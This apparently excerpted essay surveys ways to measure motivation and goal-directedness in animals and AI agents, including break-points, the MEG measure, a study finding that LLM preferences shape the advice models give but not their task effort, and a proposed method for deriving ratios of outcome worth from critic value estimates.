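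Animal researchers increase the work required for a reward until the animal stops responding. This break-point is an estimate of the most work the animal will do for the reward. Demand curves use more of the data by plotting how much the animal takes at each work requirement. Two rats that eat equally when food requires no work may differ a great deal when each pellet requires fifty lever presses, so a single value estimate at one work requirement can't replace the curve.

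Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson divide reward into liking, wanting and learning. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside a full bowl of food, but if someone puts sugar in their mouths, they lick their lips as other rats do. On Berridge and Robinson's account, these rats still like food but no longer want it.

In 2013, Berridge and a different Robinson, Mike, showed that rats can want an outcome that their past experience predicts will be bad. The rats learned that a particular lever signalled a squirt of intensely salty water, and they kept away from it. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The rats approached the lever at once, before they had tasted the salt while deficient. A value stored from past experience would have kept them away. Some models can produce this behaviour by recalculating an outcome's value from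 the body's present needs, but the drive then depends on more than the stored value.

Yael Niv and colleagues explain another part of motivation, the speed at which an animal acts. Suppose that acting after a delay of τ has an energy cost of C/τ, because hurrying is tiring. Waiting also costs R̄τ, where R̄ is the average reward that the animal could be earning per second. (Here τ is a time and not a temperature.) The total, C/τ + R̄τ, is smallest when

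τ = √(C/R̄)

With C at 4, an animal earning 1 per second should take 2 seconds over each action, and one earning 4 per second should take 1 second. The second animal should hurry even over a dull task, because each second spent on it delays better rewards. Niv and colleagues suggest that the background level of dopamine signals the average reward rate.

The height of a value estimate can affect how an agent acts, which gives some support for reading it as a measure of wanting. In a task without an end, the average reward makes up a large shared part of every state's value. That part cancels when the agent chooses between actions of equal length, but it matters when the agent chooses how fast to work. However, it reflects how valuable the agent's time is in general, so a rat that runs quickly to a water spout in a rich environment may want the water no more than a slower rat does. A constant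 reward every second, whatever the rats did, would raise both rats' estimates without giving either a reason to hurry.

Much of this applies to trained networks too, because it follows from choosing between options that take time or effort. Any agent can face a task too easy to reveal its ceiling, and any agent that chooses its own pace has to consider what else it could do with the time. But researchers can't use the biological methods to separate a network's liking from its wanting, because it has no dopamine to remove and usually no facial reactions. The ethical side of commitment may not transfer either. *A Hybrid View of Commitment* (Alonso, 2024) notes that ethicists associate commitment mainly with endorsing a norm, while philosophers of action associate it with intending to act.

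Even in people, persistence is an imperfect measure of motivation. *Resisting, Recognizing, and Returning* (Moshontz and Hoyle, 2020) points out that people pause and resume everyday goals many times, and that whether they persist depends on more than willpower and motivation. Similarly, a language model working through a long task may drop a goal because the instruction is no longer in its input. If the developer programs the system to add the plan to the input again every ten steps, the model may persist for hours with the same weights.

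### How well a goal predicts behaviour

If value estimates are a poor guide to commitment, one alternative is to study behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). An agent scores highly with respect to a goal if we can predict its actions well by assuming it is pursuing that goal.

The calculation begins with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success that an agent could reach, the method then finds the most random way of behaving that would reach it. In standard decision problems this gives a family of softmax policies, running from random choice to perfect pursuit as a parameter β increases. (β is the inverse of a temperature.) The score comes from the member of the family that best predicts what the agent actually does:

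MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the second term subtracts what random guessing would achieve. In a task with several decisions, the total score is the sum of the scores for each decision.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction of the mouse's behaviour also gives going towards the cheese a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

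MEG avoids the problem of reward scale. If we double every utility, the best β halves, and the predictions and the score stay the same. Adding a constant to every utility has no effect either. Multiplying the utilities by a negative number also leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that avoided the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could put a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

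But MEG doesn't measure how much an outcome is worth to an agent. The two softmax robots had the same indifference point, although all of one robot's rewards and tolls were ten times larger. At the lowest toll, they turned left 75% and 99.998% of the time, which gives scores of about 0.13 and 0.69. They would make the same trade-offs, so the difference reflects decisiveness. At the indifference point, each turns left half the time and scores zero, although each is as willing to pay a toll for the parcel as before. Burdman's mathematician, who wants a proposition to be true but can't affect it, would also score zero, because no agent can be goal-directed towards something outside its influence, as MacDermott and colleagues prove.

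MEG and a value estimate can also move in opposite directions. In a small grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. A larger goal is easier to reach, so we would expect a critic's estimate to rise, but the MEG score for the true reward fell. When many ways of behaving reach a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. By this measure, the behavior of the robot beside its letter is little evidence that it is pursuing anything.

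When MacDermott and colleagues searched for the utility function that best predicted the same policies, the MEG scores stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted their behaviour better. Similarly, "reach this restaurant" probably predicts most of the students' moves after the push in the restaurant game better than "reach a restaurant quickly" does. MEG could therefore detect commitment, but only if the researcher included the narrower goal.

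The choice of goals to test is a serious weakness of the method. If the choice of utility function is free enough, some function of an agent's own actions will predict any fixed behaviour perfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. The score also depends on the situations the agent is in. In CoinRun's training levels, the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level would predict the agent's behaviour equally well. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment, and may be impractical in large environments.

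Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. They train a classifier to estimate how much more likely a policy would be if it came from nearly maximising a randomly chosen reward function than if it came from a less goal-directed source, such as random choice. This measure also gives evidence that an agent has a goal, but it doesn't show how much the agent would sacrifice for that goal.

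### Preferences that show in advice but not in effort

The gap between choosing and trying appears in current language models. Probes and choice experiments show that these models have fairly consistent preferences. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tests whether such preferences affect what models do when the models aren't told to act on them.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute took 72 entities that a user might donate to, asked five frontier models which they preferred in every pair, and ranked the entities by chess-style ratings. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities should get a donation. The rankings from this advice closely matched the preference rankings, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were 0.80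 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give donation advice when it involved lower-ranked entities.

Slama and colleagues then told the models that good work would earn money for a particular entity. On yes-or-no reading questions, two models were only very slightly more accurate when a preferred entity stood to gain. In one of them, accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%. Another model tended to do worse for the entities it preferred, though this was significant on only one of the two sets of questions. The remaining two models showed no clear effect.

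The longer tasks came closer to testing effort. The models worked as agents, with a command line, Python and web search, on 53 problems from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. Slama and colleagues compared performance for each model's five favourite entities with performance for its five least favourite, and found no significant difference for any model on either benchmark.

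A preference can therefore predict almost perfectly what a model recommends and have no detectable effect on how well the model works. This is a problem for the premise that we can infer one from the other. The recommendations may slightly overstate the preferences, because the models were told that the decision was subjective and may have taken this as an invitation to use their own tastes. Slama and colleagues also kept reasoning to a minimum, so a model with time to think about who would benefit might behave differently.

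The null result on the agentic tasks is weak evidence, though. The study used only ten entities, with five attempts per task for each, so it could easily have missed a small effect, as Slama and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences when a user needs something done. Brehm's theory offers a related explanation. A model that already does its best for every user cannot try harder for a favourite cause, and the experiment did not penalise effort, so the model had no reason to try less hard for the others.

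## How to build and test a measure of strength from value estimates

Value estimates leave out much of what makes an agent committed to a goal, but they do depend on how much an outcome is worth to the agent. In simple cases, three steps can separate that worth from the agent's chances of reaching the outcome, the delay before it, the other rewards within reach and the reward scale.

### From an estimate to a ratio

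Suppose a delivery robot can collect a painting, a poster and a few small rewards on its round. At the start of the round, its critic's estimate is 8. If someone takes the painting out of the building and runs the critic again, the estimate is 2. The painting therefore accounts for 6 of the 8, since the value of the poster and the small rewards is included in both estimates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

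That 6 still depends on the robot's prospects. The robot gets the painting on 75% of rounds, and the delay shrinks its value by a factor of 0.8. Dividing by both gives the painting's worth:

6 / (0.75 × 0.8) = 10

The painting's worth of 10 is in units of the training reward, which the designer chose. We can remove the units by dividing by the worth of a reference outcome, such as the poster. Taking the poster away lowers the estimate by 1.6. The robot always gets the poster, and the discount is again 0.8, so the poster's worth is 1.6/0.8 = 2. The painting is therefore worth 10/2 = 5 times as much as the poster.

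| Step | Painting | Poster | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the estimate without the outcome | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 6.4 = 1.6 | other rewards |
| Divide by chance and discount | 10 | 2 | the robot's prospects |
| Divide by the poster's worth | 5 | 1 | the reward scale |

If the designer had multiplied every reward by 100, removing the painting would lower the estimate from 800 to 200. The two worths would be 1,000 and 200, and the ratio would still be 5.

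An engineer can find the chance and the delay by running the robot many times from the same state and recording how often it gets the painting and how long it takes. Dividing the drop in the critic's estimate by these figures gives the right worth only if the critic's forecast is accurate. If the critic behaves as if the chance were 90%, its estimate will drop by 7.2 when the painting is gone, and dividing by the true figures will wrongly give a worth of 12. The engineer should therefore first compare the critic's estimate with the average return over the same runs.

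Small errors matter most when the divisor is small. If each drop in the estimate could be wrong by 0.4 either way, the error in the painting's drop could put the ratio anywhere from about 4.7 to 5.3, but the error in the poster's drop could put it anywhere from 4 to 6.7. A good reference outcome is therefore one the agent cares about a fair amount and usually gets. If the robot found the painting on only 5% of rounds, the second step would multiply any error by 25.

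### How to take an outcome away

Researchers have used the subtraction before to explain why game-playing programs move as they do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) computed the Q-value of an action in Ms. Pac-Man before and after painting over one object with the background colour. They counted the object as good for the agent if the Q-value fell and bad if it rose. They didn't divide the difference by chance or delay, so a pellet next to the player could look much more important than an identical pellet across the maze.

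Overwriting an object's pixels can produce a screen that the game would never show, and a network's output for such a screen may mean little. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, recommend changing the game's state and letting the game draw the new screen. They also warn that a change can alter more than the experimenter intended. If the painting was blocking a doorway, removing it also gives the robot a shortcut, so the estimate changes for two reasons.

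*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes edits of this more careful kind in a strategy game, such as turning a friendly object into an enemy or a city into a fort. The program measured each edit's effect on the estimate for each type of reward separately. The researchers divided each type's results by the largest effect for that type to make the displays comparable. This makes small effects visible, but it discards the relative sizes of effects across reward types, which a ratio of worths depends on.

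### When outcomes compete

All three steps rely on the agent being able to pursue one outcome without giving up anything elsewhere. The delivery robot passes both the painting and the poster on its round, so it can collect both. The method fails badly for the mail robot at the junction, because that robot has to choose.

With both items available, the mail robot's best value is 8.1, from the parcel. If someone removes the parcel, the robot goes for the letter and the estimate falls to 4. The drop is 4.1, and dividing it by the discount of 0.81 gives a worth of about 5.1 for a parcel that is worth 10. If someone removes the letter instead, the estimate doesn't change at all, because the robot wasn't going to fetch it. The letter seems to be worth nothing, although the robot would go for it if the parcel disappeared. (The 4.1 is the robot's reservation price for the corridor, not the parcel's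 worth.)

A simple check can often detect this problem. It compares the sum of the drops in the value estimate when each outcome is removed alone with the drop when both are removed together. For the delivery robot, the separate drops of 6 and 1.6 add up to 7.6, which equals the joint drop from 8 to 0.4. For the mail robot, the separate drops add up to 4.1, but the joint drop is 8.1. Outcomes that help each other would fail the check in the other direction. For example, a pickaxe and a diamond are each of little use to an agent without the other, so the separate drops would add up to more than the joint drop.

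### A fork in one state

Reward shaping causes a different problem, because the subtraction compares two states and shaping can change their values by different amounts. Suppose the delivery robot's designer used a potential that is 5 higher when the painting is in the building. Shaping lowers each state's value by its potential, so the estimate is now 3 with the painting and still 2 without it. The drop is only 1, so the painting's calculated worth is 1.67 and the ratio falls from 5 to 0.83. The painting now appears to be worth less than the poster, although the robot's best behaviour hasn't changed.

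The repair is to compare two actions in the same state. Put the robot at a fork where one branch leads to the poster for certain and the other gives it some chance of the painting and otherwise nothing, with the same delay on both. Then vary the odds and find the point at which the critic's Q-values for the two branches are equal:

- poster: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
- a 20% chance of the painting: 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6

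The agent is indifferent between a certain poster and a 20% chance of the painting, so the painting is worth 1/0.2 = 5 posters. If the potential at the fork is 5, shaping lowers both Q-values to −3.4, so they stay equal. They also stay equal if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this comparison loses little information, since an agent's advantages determine its reward function except for shaping and the spreading of rewards over next states.

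The fork also deals with competing outcomes. The robot has to give up one item to get the other, but the experimenter has chosen exactly what it gives up.

If the delays differ, the experimenter needs to correct for the extra discounting. With γ at 0.9 and the painting arriving two steps later than the poster, the critic would value the gamble and the poster equally when the chance of getting the painting was about 24.7%. Taking 1/0.247 would give a ratio of 4.05, and dividing by the extra discount of 0.81 restores the 5. If the critic valued the poster above even a guaranteed painting, the experimenter should instead compare a gamble on the poster with a guaranteed painting.

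Many critics estimate only V, so the engineer has to calculate each branch's value as r + γV(s′). The reward r must include any shaping bonus on that step. Without the bonus, the potential of the next state doesn't cancel, and the shaping problem returns. The critic's estimates also have to reflect the odds, so the robot must have encountered forks with visible odds during training.

The gamble makes it possible to get a ratio, whereas asking how the agent ranks outcomes that are sure to happen may give only an order. Skalse and colleagues show that, in some tasks, even error-free comparisons between definite runs of events reveal only their order.

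Neuroscientists have used similar forks to calibrate a signal in the brain. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, let two monkeys choose between a sure amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. If 0.1 ml has a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then 0.76 ml has a utility of 0.5. Further gambles with 0.76 ml as one of the amounts gave more points on the monkey's utility curve. The curves predicted the monkeys' indifference points well for 12 new gambles.

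Stauffer and colleagues then recorded dopamine neurons while the monkeys received juice without making any choice. An unexpected extra 0.15 ml produced a much larger response where the utility curve was steep than where it was shallow. It was a good idea to use each monkey's choices to establish what the juice was worth to it before testing whether the internal signal matched.

The monkey results also show why the fork should vary odds rather than amounts. The average of 0.1 and 1.2 ml is 0.65 ml, but the amount with utility halfway between theirs was 0.76 ml, so utility didn't rise in proportion to the amount of juice. A second poster might likewise be worth less to the robot than the first. If so, the number of posters it would give up for a painting could differ from 5, even with a perfect critic.

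### Critics that keep outcomes separate

In some agents, nobody has to remove an outcome to find its share of the estimate, because the critic computes each share separately. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, start from the fact that many reward functions are weighted sums of components. They give the critic one output per component, and the total is

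Q(s,a) = w₁Q₁(s,a) + w₂Q₂(s,a) + …

Here wᵢ is the weight of component i, and Qᵢ is the discounted amount of that component that the agent can expect under its current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues built this into soft actor-critic. Their best version did slightly better than ordinary soft actor-critic across eight simulated control tasks, though a naive version did significantly worse.

Estimating the value of each reward component separately makes errors easier to find. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agent's estimate for the crash component sometimes rose above zero after the agent had learned to land, although crashing never earns a positive reward. If the agent estimated only the total, an error like this could be mistaken for a higher expected reward from landing.

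MacGlashan and colleagues also introduced an influence metric, which measures how much removing one component would change the agent's decision. Their agents choose continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. The metric compares the direction in which the critic would push the action with and without the component. Because the components' values are added together, the difference depends only on how steeply that component's value changes with the action. A component whose value is the same for every action therefore has no influence, however large that value is.

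The same idea applies to the mail robot's junction. Suppose the robot also gets a large reward for keeping its battery charged, which it will receive whichever way it turns:

| Component | Value if the robot turns left | Value if it turns right | Effect of removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 50 | 50 | none |
| Parcel | 8.1 | 0 | the robot turns right |
| Letter | 0 | 4 | none |

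The battery makes up most of the total estimate but has no effect on the choice. The letter has no effect on the choice either, because the parcel outweighs it, yet the letter is still worth 4. Influence shows what drives a particular decision, but it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of worth.

The influence of each reward on an agent's decisions can change within seconds while the rewards themselves stay the same. MacGlashan and colleagues followed a simulated two-legged robot across an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward had the most influence until the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, when the penalty for falling had more. The forward reward dominated again once the robot was stable, and the penalty dominated again when the robot later got stuck.

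Influence can also reveal shaping bonuses that are less harmless than their designer may have assumed. If a separate component holds a shaping bonus of the safe form, the component's correct value is −Φ(s) for every action, so it should have no influence. In Lunar Lander, the bonuses for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, which MacGlashan and colleagues interpreted as a possible sign of overreliance on shaping. Either those bonuses didn't have the safe form, or the critic's estimates for them were wrong.

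MacGlashan and colleagues list several of the method's limits. The component values describe one learned policy, so they don't show what the agent would do if someone changed the weights and retrained it. The link to behaviour is also weaker when the policy learns from actual returns and not from the critic. A more serious problem for measuring motivation is that the designer chooses the components. The coin was the only source of reward in CoinRun, so a decomposed critic would have had a single output, labelled "coin", which would have included value that depended on the wall.

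Developers of generative models now also use critics with several outputs. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on three rewards did better on all three when each reward had its own value head than when they shared one. *Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models* reports that a similar critic improved PPO training of language models on search tasks and mathematics. Both papers use the separate outputs to improve training, but a researcher could also use them to compare what each reward contributes at a fork.

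Successor features go a step further and separate an outcome's worth from the chance and delay of getting it. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step by a list of features, φ, and assume that the reward is the sum of the features multiplied by a list of weights, w. The Q-value is then

Q(s,a) = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

where ψᵢ is the expected discounted total of feature i. If the feature is "collects the painting", which happens at most once, ψ is simply the chance multiplied by the discount:

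| Feature | ψ | w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| Poster | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Small rewards | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 8 |

A researcher could read the ratio of 5 directly from the weights. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the weights could represent an agent's tastes, as when water becomes more desirable to a thirsty animal. They add that a weight might reflect how available something is, in which case the measure would again depend partly on chance.

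The weights have a clear meaning only if the features do. Suppose a network learns its own features, and one adds the painting and the poster while another subtracts the poster from the painting. Weights of 6 and 4 on these features produce the same rewards as before, 6 + 4 = 10 for the painting and 6 − 4 = 2 for the poster, but neither weight is the reward for anything the robot can collect. The fork avoids this problem because it uses only the total Q-values.

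### A proposed experiment

Researchers could test whether the ratio measures what it should by changing one thing at a time in training and checking which numbers change. The design below is a proposal, and its figures are predictions.

The baseline agent is the delivery robot, which reconsiders its plan at every step. Researchers would train it and four variants several times each. All five would also face forks with visible odds, where researchers could record each agent's switching point, the odds at which it chooses the painting half the time. They would take the raw estimate and the three-step ratio from the critic at the start of an ordinary round.

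| Change in training | Raw estimate | Ratio of painting to poster | Agent's own switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 8 | 5 | 20% |
| All rewards multiplied by 10 | 80 | 5 | 20% |
| Only the painting's reward doubled | 14 | 10 | 10% |
| Only the painting's odds raised, from 75% to 100% | 10 | 5 | 20% |
| Only the rule for reconsidering changed, so that the robot keeps to its plan unless it fails | about 8 | 5 | 20% |

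The raw estimate rises in three of the variants, but the painting matters more to the robot, relative to the poster, in only one of them. The size of the rise would not show which variant produced it, either. Raising the painting's reward from 10 to about 13.3 would produce an estimate of 10, and so would raising its odds to 100%.

If changing only the odds changed the ratio, dividing by the probability would have failed, probably because the critic's estimate of the odds was wrong. If doubling the painting's reward doubled the ratio but left the switching point at 20%, the critic would have learned about the increase in reward but the actor wouldn't have.

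Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number should not change the switching point, although it may make the choices around it more consistent, as it did for the two robots facing tolls. The experiment should therefore use the switching point rather than how often the agent chooses the painting at fixed odds.

Some training methods would spoil the test by altering the rewards. With DQN's clipping, the painting and the poster would both be worth 1 even in the baseline, so the agent would have no reason to gamble unless the painting was certain. *GDPO* (2026), a method for training language models on several rewards, normalises each reward separately. Doubling a reward before that step would have no effect, so the experimenter would have to change a weight applied after normalisation.

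Researchers should run the experiment with both Q-learning and PPO. A Q-learning agent that always takes the action with the higher Q-value necessarily switches actions where its Q-values cross, so its results mainly check the three-step arithmetic. PPO is the harder test because its actor selects actions without using the critic's value estimates.

None of the three numbers should change much in the last variant, where only the rule for reconsidering changes. The agent's behavior should differ when something more valuable comes within reach on the way to the painting, as it did with the bold and cautious robots in the corridor.

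### Altering the estimate

The experiment shows whether the critic's estimates and the agent's choices change together. To test whether the estimates cause the choices, researchers would have to change an estimate directly and watch what the agent does.

For a Q-learning agent, the prediction is exact. The Q-value of gambling on the painting is 8 times the probability of winning it, and the Q-value of taking the poster is 1.6, so the agent should switch at 20%. Adding 0.4 to the gamble's Q-value should lower the switching point to 15%, and adding 0.8 should lower it to 10%. Adding the same amount to both Q-values should change nothing. Testing several sizes of change is much more informative than showing that a large one has some effect, since a large enough disturbance will alter almost any network's output.

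Experiments on animals show why the whole pattern of choices matters. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020), mice chose between different juices in varying amounts. When the researchers used light to inactivate the lateral orbital area of the brain, the relative values of the juices changed erratically and the choices became more variable. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation in monkeys disrupted the comparison between offers without altering their values.

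An intervention on an artificial agent could change how much the painting is worth to it, which should move the switching point. If the intervention only disrupts the comparison, the agent should still switch at about 20% but choose less consistently on both sides of that point. Someone who tested only one set of odds, such as 30%, would see fewer choices of the painting in either case and couldn't tell which had happened.

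With a PPO agent, researchers would have to make the change during training. They could raise the critic's estimate for the state that follows the gamble, continue training, and see whether the switching point falls. If it doesn't, the ratio describes the critic and has little connection to what the agent will do.

Some language models have value estimates that researchers could alter and test immediately. *MAVIS* (2025) trains a separate value model for each objective and uses these models to guide what the original language model writes. Changing one of the value models should therefore change the next response. But the estimates belong to a system built around the language model, and they may not match any preference inside the language model itself.

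### Checks in unfamiliar states

An actor and a critic that agree throughout training can still disagree in a new environment, as they did at the wall in CoinRun. The experimenter should therefore repeat the forks in new buildings and separate the painting from whatever usually accompanied it. If the painting always hung in a red room, some forks should offer the painting in a blue room, and others should offer a red room without the painting.

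Atrey and colleagues did something similar with Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Maps of what affected one agent's output highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which fits a popular claim that trained agents learn to aim the ball at such tunnels. But when the researchers mirrored the brick pattern, the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel to its new position. They also found 46 claims about agents in papers using these maps, and only three came with further or more direct experimental evidence.

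Even a perfect critic's Q-values may not be enough to predict how an agent will behave when its environment changes. Suppose a chute gives a robot a painting or a mirror with equal odds, and using the chute has a Q-value of 5. The painting could be worth 10 to the robot and the mirror nothing, or each could be worth 5. If someone alters the chute so that it always gives a mirror, the robot should behave very differently in these two cases, although its Q-values in training were the same. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, the Q-values from one environment may put no limit on the average rewards in another, wherever an action's consequences differ between the two. Researchers can address this by testing the painting and the mirror at separate forks before anyone changes the chute.

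### Comparing agents and testing commitment

Suppose the ratio passes all these tests. It will then show how much the painting matters to a robot relative to the poster, but a higher ratio in one robot than in another may only mean that the second robot cares more about posters. The choice of reference outcome can even reverse the comparison:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of painting, poster and map | 10, 2, 4 | 10, 5, 1 |
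| Painting relative to poster | 5 | 2 |
| Painting relative to map | 2.5 | 10 |

Robot A wants the painting more if we measure in posters, but robot B wants it more if we measure in maps. Stauffer and colleagues faced the same problem with two monkeys that drank the same juice. They didn't average the animals' data because they had no common anchor points for the two utility scales.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduces EPIC, a method that compares whole reward functions after removing the effects of shaping and scale. EPIC could show that the two robots have different priorities, but not that one cares more about everything, because it treats a reward function and the same function multiplied by 100 as identical. Comparing strengths between agents still requires someone to decide which outcome counts as equally important to both. Using several reference outcomes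 would at least show how much the result depends on that decision.

Commitment has to be tested separately, because the choice at the fork shows only what an agent chooses when it first compares its options. After a robot has set out for the painting, experimenters could block the usual route, offer it something better, or tell it that the odds of success have fallen, and record when it gives up. They should match the robots' information and alternatives, or a robot that merely expects to find the painting round the next corner will look more committed than one that doesn't. Two robots that both switch at 20% may still differ in how long they search when the painting isn't in its usual place, and experimenters would have to hide it and time the searches to find out.
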